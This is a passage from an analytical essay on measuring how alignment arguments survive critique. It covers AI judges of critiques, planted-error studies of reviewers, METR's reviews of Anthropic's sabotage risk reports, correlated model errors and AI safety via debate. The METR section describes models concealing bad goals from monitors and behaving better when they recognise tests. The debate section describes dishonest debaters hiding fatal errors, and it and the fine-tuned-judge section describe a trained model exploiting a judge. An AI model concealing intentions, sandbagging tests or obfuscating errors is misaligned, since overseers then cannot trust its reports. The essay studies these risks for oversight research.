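They average this over all the pairs for each position, and then over all positions, to get the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. Because of the weighting, reversing two critiques that the expert thought were almost equally good adds little to a model's error.

For example, suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model reverses the first two, which the expert rated 0.6 apart, and orders the other two pairs correctly. Its error is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If it had reversed only the two weak critiques, the error would have been 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07.

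This measure doesn't account for how high the ratings are, which is a serious limitation for survival scores. A judge who gave Aunt Dahlia's two critics 0.9 and 0.95 would have the order right and a loss of zero, but would still uphold the worthless critique. Cooper and colleagues had good reason to use a ranking, because measures based on absolute ratings, such as mean squared error, can reward a model for guessing the average quality of the critiques or for keeping its ratings close to the middle. By mean squared error, only a few frontier models in 2025 did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3, which is a poor result for anyone who wants to use a fixed threshold.

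A second measure compares absolute ratings. Half of it is the difference in overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of the differences on the remaining scales, in which the product of strength and centrality gets the most weight. If the human rater found a critique too unclear to follow, the measure uses only the clarity and overall scores.

### How far the raters agreed

To see how subjective the ratings were, Cooper and colleagues had several people rate critiques from the same set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. At first, none of them saw the others' ratings. They then discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself,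 not just because others disagreed.

Using the second measure, Cooper and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings were from the group's average final rating:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 | 0.169 |
| Critiques that everyone rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 | 0.153 |

The raters agreed fairly closely even before they talked, and more closely than GPT-5, the best model at the time. Their agreement after talking is weaker evidence, since people who discuss something for eight hours may talk each other into the same mistake.

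Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. The discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three remained large.

In one dispute, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters disagreed about how compelling this was. In the third dispute, the position was that the state should enforce ethnic quotas in every residential district. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters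 could not agree on how far the author had already taken that into account.

The overall ratings for the last two were:

| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born without legs | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Right to choose where to live | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Suppose a rating of 0.5 is enough to defeat an argument. Both positions survive if Cooper is the adjudicator, and neither survives if Kastner is. If Nguyen or Oesterheld adjudicates, the position on quotas survives but the one on freedom does not.

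Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes judgments much less subjective but can't make them fully objective. Their best evidence is a critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. But they did not report having the same people rate the conclusions for comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

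The advantage also disappears when a critique just denies a contested view, because the rater then has to decide who is right. Examples that appeal to intuition have a similar effect, since people's intuitions tend to match their conclusions. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences in interpretation, but they admit other raters might have produced different results. I expect this problem to matter more for alignment arguments that rest on a hunch about what training tends to produce.

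One person, Cooper, also rated nearly all the critiques, including 946 of the 951 in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later version. The later version has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of its critiques must have had only one rater. A model's LMCA score therefore mostly measures how closely it agrees with Cooper.

The other raters provide a partial check. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the 209 critiques both rated, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Nguyen and Kastner, who rated fewer critiques, came almost as close.

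Cooper's ratings also improved when she went back over them. In the test with 52 critiques, her first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average. She then rechecked most of them, before seeing what the others thought, and the distance fell to 0.077. She could see the best AI judges' verdicts while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than the second look itself. Anyone running critique rounds could do the same with little extra effort.

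### How well models judge

In tests in September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error against Cooper's ratings, at 0.080. OpenAI's o3-pro had 0.083, Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, and GPT-3.5 had 0.158. Random ratings, which put about half the pairs in the wrong order, had an error of 0.173, so reversing every pair would give about 0.35. GPT-5 still made nearly a quarter of that maximum error.

A "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before answering, hardly helped. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this mode mostly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. Their prompt told every model to think step by step, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for judging critiques.

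These models are now old. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks:

- LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index.
- ACCoRD (20%), which tests whether a model's views are consistent. For instance, a model should not consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
- DTBench (20%), a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

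Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in LMCA's human ratings limits the best achievable score to about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues tentatively expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year. But 40% of the index is unrelated to judging critiques, so 73.6 does not measure how well Opus 5 would judge them.

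The public leaderboard also lists LMCA separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes those scores and explains that they are correlations. A score of 85, the estimated ceiling, means a correlation of 0.85 between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. The scores can't be compared directly with the ranking errors from 2025.

Like the ranking error, a correlation doesn't show whether a model's ratings are consistently too high or too low. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, but with a threshold of 0.5 the experts would uphold one critique and the model would uphold two. Before using a top-ranked model as an adjudicator, a scorer would have to compare its rulings with human ones and adjust the threshold.

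Models can also rate critiques that no person has seen. Cooper and colleagues give a model the rubric and three rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a fourth. They describe the model's ratings as fairly accurate. This could make it practical to run many rounds of critique, although people would still have to rate a few critiques of each argument first.

### A fine-tuned judge

Training on expert ratings can improve a weaker model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an experiment with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning, then averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This method produces the same rating every time and doesn't require people to write out their reasoning as training material.

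Training pushed the model's probabilities toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, which penalized small errors less than large ones. In five runs of the experiment, each with a different split of the data into training and test sets, the trained model always did better than the original. It closed about half the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

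Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. In one of the test sets, the researchers looked at the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 worthless AI-written critiques and 4 of the 42 human-written ones. It may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. But how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset could explain part of the difference. They used AI judges to select model-written critiques, and deliberately kept some that the judges had overrated. The flaws in those critiques are probably harder to spot than the flaws in typical AI-written ones.

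The trained model could have learned a shortcut, such as marking down anything that sounds like AI. To test this, the researchers rewrote the critiques in different words. The trained model kept its advantage, so it had not just memorized the wording of its training data. Even before training, the ratings barely changed between the original and rewritten critiques, which suggests that particular phrases weren't causing the model's errors. But the researchers point out that other superficial cues could survive a rewrite.

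The results were less clear for Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they ran one division of the data for twelve passes instead of three. The ranking error on the English critiques was 0.1106 before training, 0.0758 after three passes and 0.0532 after twelve. On the Mandarin versions, it fell from 0.0980 to 0.0835 and then 0.0547.

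These results suggest that an automatic judge that is inexpensive to run is feasible, at least for critiques like those in LMCA. The researchers expect problems if someone trains another model to score well with this judge, because that model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. A critic trained that way would win rounds it should lose.

### What wrong rulings do to the score

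An adjudicator can lower the survival score by upholding a worthless critique of a sound argument, or raise it by rejecting a good critique of a flawed one. Suppose 100 arguments each face one critique. Forty of the critiques identify a fatal flaw, and the other 60 are worthless critiques of sound arguments. With perfect rulings, 60% of the arguments survive. If the adjudicator instead gets 10% of each kind wrong, four flawed arguments survive and six sound ones fall. Ten arguments then have the wrong result, but the score drops only to 58%.

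More generally, let $S$ be the survival score with perfect rulings, $w$ the share of worthless critiques that the adjudicator upholds, and $m$ the share of good critiques that the adjudicator rejects. With one critique per argument, the score becomes

$$
S' = m + (1 - w - m)S
$$

Wrong rulings make groups of arguments look more alike. If 90% of one group and 40% of another should survive critique, an adjudicator who is wrong 20% of the time in both directions would report survival rates of 74% and 44%, shrinking the gap from 50 points to 30. This assumes the adjudicator errs equally often on both groups, which may be false if one contains more AI-written text.

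When critics can raise many objections, upholding a worthless critique does more harm than rejecting a good one. One upheld critique is enough to defeat an argument, so every worthless critique is another chance for a sound argument to fall. If an adjudicator wrongly upholds 5% of worthless critiques, and the mistakes are independent, about 40% of the sound arguments that face ten worthless critiques each will be defeated. If the adjudicator rejects a good critique, another critic may still describe the same flaw more clearly.

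If the untrained Qwen model were the adjudicator and upheld every critique it rated 0.9 or higher, a sound argument would survive five worthless AI-written critiques like those in the test set only 18% of the time. It would survive five worthless human-written ones 59% of the time. Both figures again assume that the model's mistakes are independent.

A scorer could require a second adjudicator to confirm every upheld critique. If each adjudicator independently upholds 5% of worthless critiques and 90% of good ones, both would uphold only 0.25% of the worthless ones. Ten worthless critiques would then defeat about 2.5% of sound arguments, compared with 40% under a single adjudicator. But the pair would uphold only 81% of the good critiques. The benefit would be smaller if the two adjudicators tended to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would.

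## How many flaws human and AI critics find

An adjudicator can rule only on the flaws that critics report, so a survival score depends on how good the critics are at finding them. Suppose an argument contains ten flaws. Ann finds three of them and also raises two objections that are simply wrong. Ben finds three flaws, two of which Ann had already found, and raises one wrong objection. Studies of critics often merge three quantities that this example keeps apart:

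- Flaws found: each critic found 30% of the flaws, and together they found four, or 40%.
- False alarms: three of their nine objections were wrong.
- Flaws that no critic found: there are six, and neither Ann nor Ben can tell that they exist.

None of these is the detection rate, because one fatal flaw defeats an argument. If Ann's three flaws were all trivial, the argument would survive her review even though she found as many as Ben. Researchers also can't count the missed flaws without knowing where they are, so most of the firm numbers come from experiments with planted flaws.

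### Planted errors in peer review

Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way since the 1990s. In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues described writing up a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, putting ten major errors into it and sending it to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported sending *BMJ* reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran the largest test, published in 2008. They put nine major errors into each of three papers and, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, removed anything that identified the original authors.

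| Experiment | Major errors planted | Reviewers | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 203 | about 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | about 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 in each of three papers | 418–522 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 |

In all three experiments, the reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors. In Baxt's experiment, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, and this is the kind of error that matters most in an argument.

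These figures probably understate how well the reviewers could have done. They were advising an editor, who doesn't need a complete list of errors to reject a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one *BMJ* reviewer recalled getting a paper with eight planted errors, apparently Godlee's. The reviewer called it unpublishable, described three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. An experimenter counting errors would score this reviewer three out of eight, even though those three flaws would have been enough for the paper to fail a critique round.

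The reviewers' recommendations are therefore closer to a detection rate. Of the 199 who made one in Baxt's experiment, 117 (about 59%) recommended rejecting the paper, although on average they had found only a third of its major errors. Another 67 asked for revisions and 15 would have accepted it, so about 41% would have let a paper with ten major errors go forward in some form. An argument with a single fatal flaw would presumably get past more reviewers.

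Some errors were also much easier to find than others. The error Schroter's reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Medical reviewers learn to check how a trial assigned its patients. Alignment has few standard checks like this, so critics of alignment arguments may do worse.

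Among Schroter's reviewers, those trained through a workshop or a self-teaching package found about three of the nine major errors in the next paper, while untrained reviewers found about two. The benefit of the self-teaching package had disappeared after six months, according to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, which also reports that neither written feedback nor workshops improved reviews at another journal. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, though the trials' results varied a good deal. It also reports that reviewers spent a little under two hours per paper, with or without training, in the one trial that measured time.

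Reviewers don't seem to do any better with flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is usually an omission, such as not saying how the trial assigned patients, and omissions are easy to overlook. Many flaws in alignment arguments are omissions too, such as failing to consider the reporter that is honest in some situations and copies the viewer in others.

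The planted-error experiments scored reviewers only on the errors that the experimenters had inserted. If a reviewer also raised five mistaken objections, the score stayed the same. The experiments therefore give almost no information about false alarms, even though they are by far the largest body of evidence on human critics.

### AI critics and the flaws they invent

In one of the early experiments with AI critics, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. This held even for summaries that people had written to be misleading.

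Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a critic for code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs. Qualified human reviewers paid by OpenAI caught about 25%, close to the rate for medical reviewers.

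CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems it listed, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones. A detection rate for such a critic therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. People working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. They wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and they reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone because they could delete objections that made no sense.

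When an AI critic objects to code, a human reviewer can run the program, which makes bad objections easy to delete. With an alignment argument, the reviewer would have to judge each objection by thinking about it. Fluent nonsense can get through, as it did with the untrained Qwen judge. People may be fooled less often than that model, but nobody has measured this for alignment arguments.

AI critics did much worse on research papers than on code with inserted bugs. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough that the papers' authors issued corrections or retractions. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched an error on the list. Most of the other models found almost none.

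The 6.1% figure is low partly because SPOT counts any objection that isn't on its list as a false alarm, even if the objection is correct and nobody had noticed the mistake before. Federico Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem in *To Err Is Human* (December 2025) by having experts check each objection. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. The experts confirmed 263 of its 316 objections, or 83%.

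GPT-5 was newer than o3 and had a different task, so the two studies don't show how fast critics improved. Bianchi's GPT-5 checker could report its most confident findings, including small slips, whereas o3 had to find particular serious errors. The 83% measures false alarms and doesn't count the mistakes GPT-5 missed, so a critic that raised only one obvious objection per paper could score higher.

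FindTheFlaws, a 2025 collection by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, is closer to the task of critiquing arguments. It contains long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked where the reasoning in each flawed answer goes wrong. Human experts beat the best models of the time on some of these tasks. The models in all these studies are now more than a year old, and current ones would almost certainly find more flaws. But building the collection was possible only because experts could agree on the answers to its questions.

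### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Experts have also critiqued real safety arguments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Apart from the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, these reviews are the closest thing to critique rounds on important alignment arguments, because the arguments are long and partly conceptual, and Anthropic could answer the objections and revise its text.

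METR grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim in the report, but only a critical one is likely to change the report's main conclusion. For three of the reviews, it is possible to count the issues before and after Anthropic's revisions:

| Report under review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Critical issues at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
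| Sabotage risk, summer 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | 0 |
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | 0 |
| Automated research and development, February 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | 0 |

The total number of significant issues fell from 19 to 13. Some issues in the final 2025 review were new, so Anthropic may have resolved more than six. In the last row, METR removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

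METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from 20 August to 28 October. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. A small team read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

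Anthropic and METR mainly disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad goal might not be complex, because a model could learn in training never to write the goal down, which would leave no reasoning to catch. METR thought this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was low.

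One of the checklist questions uncovered a factual error. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad reasoning, it may learn to stop writing it down, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No critic could have found the error by reading the argument, because the evidence was inside the company.

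The review of the Opus 4.6 report was quicker. Anthropic shared the report on 11 February 2026, METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic sent back a revised version on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made two major objections. One was that the model might recognize tests and behave better in them, so its good results were weak evidence. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

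Anthropic's revisions addressed some of METR's smaller objections. For example, METR had objected that the original argument considered how reinforcement learning might give a model dangerous goals but neglected other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the relevant claim. But both major objections remained, and METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

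Three of the 26 points in the first Opus 4.6 review carry a note that private correspondence had resolved them. For instance, METR had wanted to know how the model performed on a test that Anthropic considered unreliable, and Anthropic confirmed that the model performed poorly. The information was missing from the report, so these objections aren't false alarms like the bugs CriticGPT invented. Whether they count against the argument depends on whether the scorer judges the published text or the company's full case.

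#### A mistake that METR missed the first time

The employee survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied more risk than Anthropic concluded there was. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its February review, METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five, but accepted that all five had changed their answers.

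That summary was wrong. METR returned to the survey when, between 6 March and 27 April, it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

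The same organization had looked at the survey two months earlier and asked dozens of questions, but missed the mistake. It found it only after Anthropic gave it more details about the follow-up. With those details, the error is as easy to check as a wrong calculation.

METR also noticed a worse problem with the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 40%. METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

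A scorer would have to record separately that the argument failed, because METR found its evidence inadequate, and that the conclusion survived, because METR supplied its own evidence for it. A scorer who asked METR only whether it agreed with Anthropic would have been told yes and counted the argument as surviving.

#### More time and more access

METR put very different amounts of effort into reviewing two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR sent staff to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people for eleven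 weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That is more than six person-months, compared with about four for all six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case combined.

The longer investigation produced a more serious disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence was again mostly private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

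The two reviews don't show that more effort finds more flaws, because they covered different sections and the larger one also had better access. Outsiders can't fully check the result either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so an adjudicator with only the public text would have to take METR's word for much of its case.

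Anthropic could also veto publication of the reviews of its February reports and of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR reports that this veto power never led it to change a conclusion. But a scorer comparing companies would need to ask whether reviewers felt less free to criticize a company that could block their work.

### Why ten copies of one model are not ten critics

METR is one group of critics, and the survey shows that a group can miss something that is there to find. The obvious remedy is to add critics, which is easy with AI because anyone can run the same model ten times. How much the extra runs help depends on why the model misses a flaw.

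If a critic has a chance $p_i$ of finding flaw $i$ in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$
1 - (1 - p_i)^n
$$

Repetition therefore works well when the model missed the flaw by bad luck. It does nothing when $p_i$ is zero, for instance because the model shares the mistaken assumption behind the argument. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and a model has a 50% chance of finding each of 60 but never notices the other 40. It finds 30 on average in one run. Compare it with critics who each have a 30% chance of finding any of the 100 flaws, independently of one another:

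| Attempts | Flaws found by copies of the model | Flaws found by the independent critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 53 | 66 |
| 10 | 60 | 97 |

A test with one attempt can't distinguish copies of a critic from independent critics. After ten attempts, the copies still miss 40 flaws, while the independent critics miss three. False alarms don't level off in the same way. If each attempt adds two new ones, ten attempts will produce twenty.

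Copies of the same model find some different errors. When Son and colleagues ran the models eight times on SPOT, the models rarely found the same error twice. A single run is therefore a poor measure of what a model can find, and an argument might survive one run and fail the next. The result doesn't show how many errors a model would still miss after a hundred runs.

Using models from different companies should help, but only partly, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached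 a similar conclusion and also found that AI judges favored models that made mistakes similar to the judges' own.

Both studies measured how models answer questions, and two models that give the same wrong answer might still find different flaws in an essay. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated critics would agree on them more often than chance. Still, shared errors are more worrying if the author is also an AI, because a critic trained on similar data may accept the same bad premise. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's argument about misalignment. The review may catch real mistakes, but it is weak evidence about mistakes that Claude and its developers share. METR recommends using several different language models for important checks of this kind and having people verify the results.

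Overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, but shared blind spots distort the estimate. The method comes from ecologists who count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If critic A finds $n_A$ flaws, critic B finds $n_B$, and they have $n_{AB}$ in common, the estimated total is

$$
\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{n_{AB}}
$$

Two runs of the model in the table would find about 30 flaws each, with about 15 in common, so the estimated total would be 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. The true total is 100, because the estimate leaves out the 40 flaws that the model can't find. Running more copies would make the scorer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

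People also share blind spots, particularly if they trained together or work in the same small field. A panel of experts and different AI models is probably the best available choice, but no study has measured how much the flaws they find in alignment arguments overlap.

### From these rates to alignment arguments

Measured detection rates vary widely. A typical medical reviewer found about 30% of the planted errors, o3 found 21% of the serious errors in published papers, and CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs. If 100 alignment arguments each had one fatal flaw and the adjudicator made no mistakes, a single critic with a 21% detection rate would let 79 of them survive, while one with an 85% rate would let 15 survive. A survival score is therefore very hard to interpret unless the scorer has measured the critics on similar arguments.

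Alignment critics may do better than medical reviewers. A flaw should be easier to find in the first section's four-line argument about deception than in a trial report's many pages of methods and results. Critics in a round also know that their job is to attack the argument, and they may have far more than two hours. METR spent weeks on each of its larger reviews and found significant issues every time.

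But finding some flaws is easier than finding the most serious one. The worst flaw in a conceptual argument may be an alternative it never considers or an assumption the whole field accepts, and no list of standard checks covers these. Nobody knows what METR missed in Anthropic's reports, so its reviews don't show whether expert critics find most of the serious flaws or only a small share. It seems reasonable to guess that a single expert would find well under half of them in an afternoon, but that guess is based mainly on medical papers and could easily be wrong in either direction.

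Planting flaws in alignment arguments would give a better estimate of how many flaws critics find, though the estimate might be too high. CriticGPT had a high detection rate on bugs that people inserted deliberately, whereas o3 had a low rate on real mistakes that researchers made and their reviewers missed. The tasks and models also differed in other ways, but a flaw that the author and every reader of the draft missed is likely to be harder to find than one that someone planted quickly.

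## What replies and further rounds add

A critique can fail because the critic misread the argument. In the diamond example, a critic might show that a dishonest reporter is possible when the builder claimed only that an honest one was probable. A hurried adjudicator might uphold this critique. The builder could correct the misreading in one sentence, which is the main reason to let authors reply. Authors can also supply missing facts, as Anthropic did when METR asked about a test result that wasn't in the report.

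But replies can also help bad arguments survive. Suppose a critic doubts that translating honestly is simpler than simulating a viewer, and the builder responds with twelve confident claims about how neural networks store information, one of which is false. The adjudicator then has twelve claims to check instead of one, and may side with the builder just because the reply sounds expert.

Replies could make both sound and flawed arguments much more likely to survive. Suppose a sound argument faces five mistaken critiques, and an adjudicator who hears no reply upholds each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the argument survives 59% of the time. If replies halve the error rate to 5%, it survives 77% of the time. Suppose also that a critic finds the fatal flaw in another argument, and the adjudicator upholds that critique 90% of the time without a reply but only 80% of the time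 with one. Replies double the share of such arguments that survive, from 10% to 20%.

Nobody has measured these rates for alignment arguments. The closest evidence comes from research on debates between AI systems.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors:

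1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The system that wins gets the reward, and the other loses by the same amount.

"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. The paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiments.

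In one example, two debaters advise someone on a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate should stop only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

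The debate never covers Alaska's summers or Bali's beaches. A full answer would be a huge tree containing every objection, every reply to those objections, and so on, while a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, each steers toward the other's weakest point, so the result on one branch is evidence about the whole tree.

Counting prime numbers is a case where this can work exactly. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million. She also has to give a count for each half of the range, and since the two must add up to her total, at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty splits a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

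Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast (polynomial-time) computations could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE. Without a debate, a judge who checks one system's answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so they offer it as an analogy for what debate might do.

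The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half is false and the debate ends in a claim the judge can check. A critique round may not meet these conditions. A debate about the diamond could easily end at "translation is simpler than simulation", which nobody can check.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Bob can also fail to do his part. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, largely about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

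They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but factoring it is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that it has no factors:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false but can't say which without information that would help factor the number. If the dishonest debater splits the two steps into a thousand narrower ranges, almost none of them contain a factor. If only one does, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the error.

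The honest debater has a proof too, in this case that the fast test is reliable. The dishonest debater can likewise respond that some step must be wrong without saying which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other insists is wrong, without being able to find the error.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments in their physics examples were harder to tell apart. They also describe a general recipe in which a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater defends the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater therefore almost always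 has some false but plausible claims to build on, and doesn't need to know which they are.

In a critique round, an author could obfuscate an argument by accident, because each reply that adds premises makes an error harder to find. If the adjudicator requires critics to locate the error, long obfuscated arguments will survive. If critics only need to say that there is probably an error somewhere, long sound arguments will be rejected too.

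Barnes and Christiano had more success with ambiguity. A debater could make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question that copy, without telling it how the debate had developed. If the copy's answers conflict with the debater's later ones, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. A scorer could do this with an AI author, but a human author would instead have to write down definitions before seeing any critiques.

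### Prover-estimator debate

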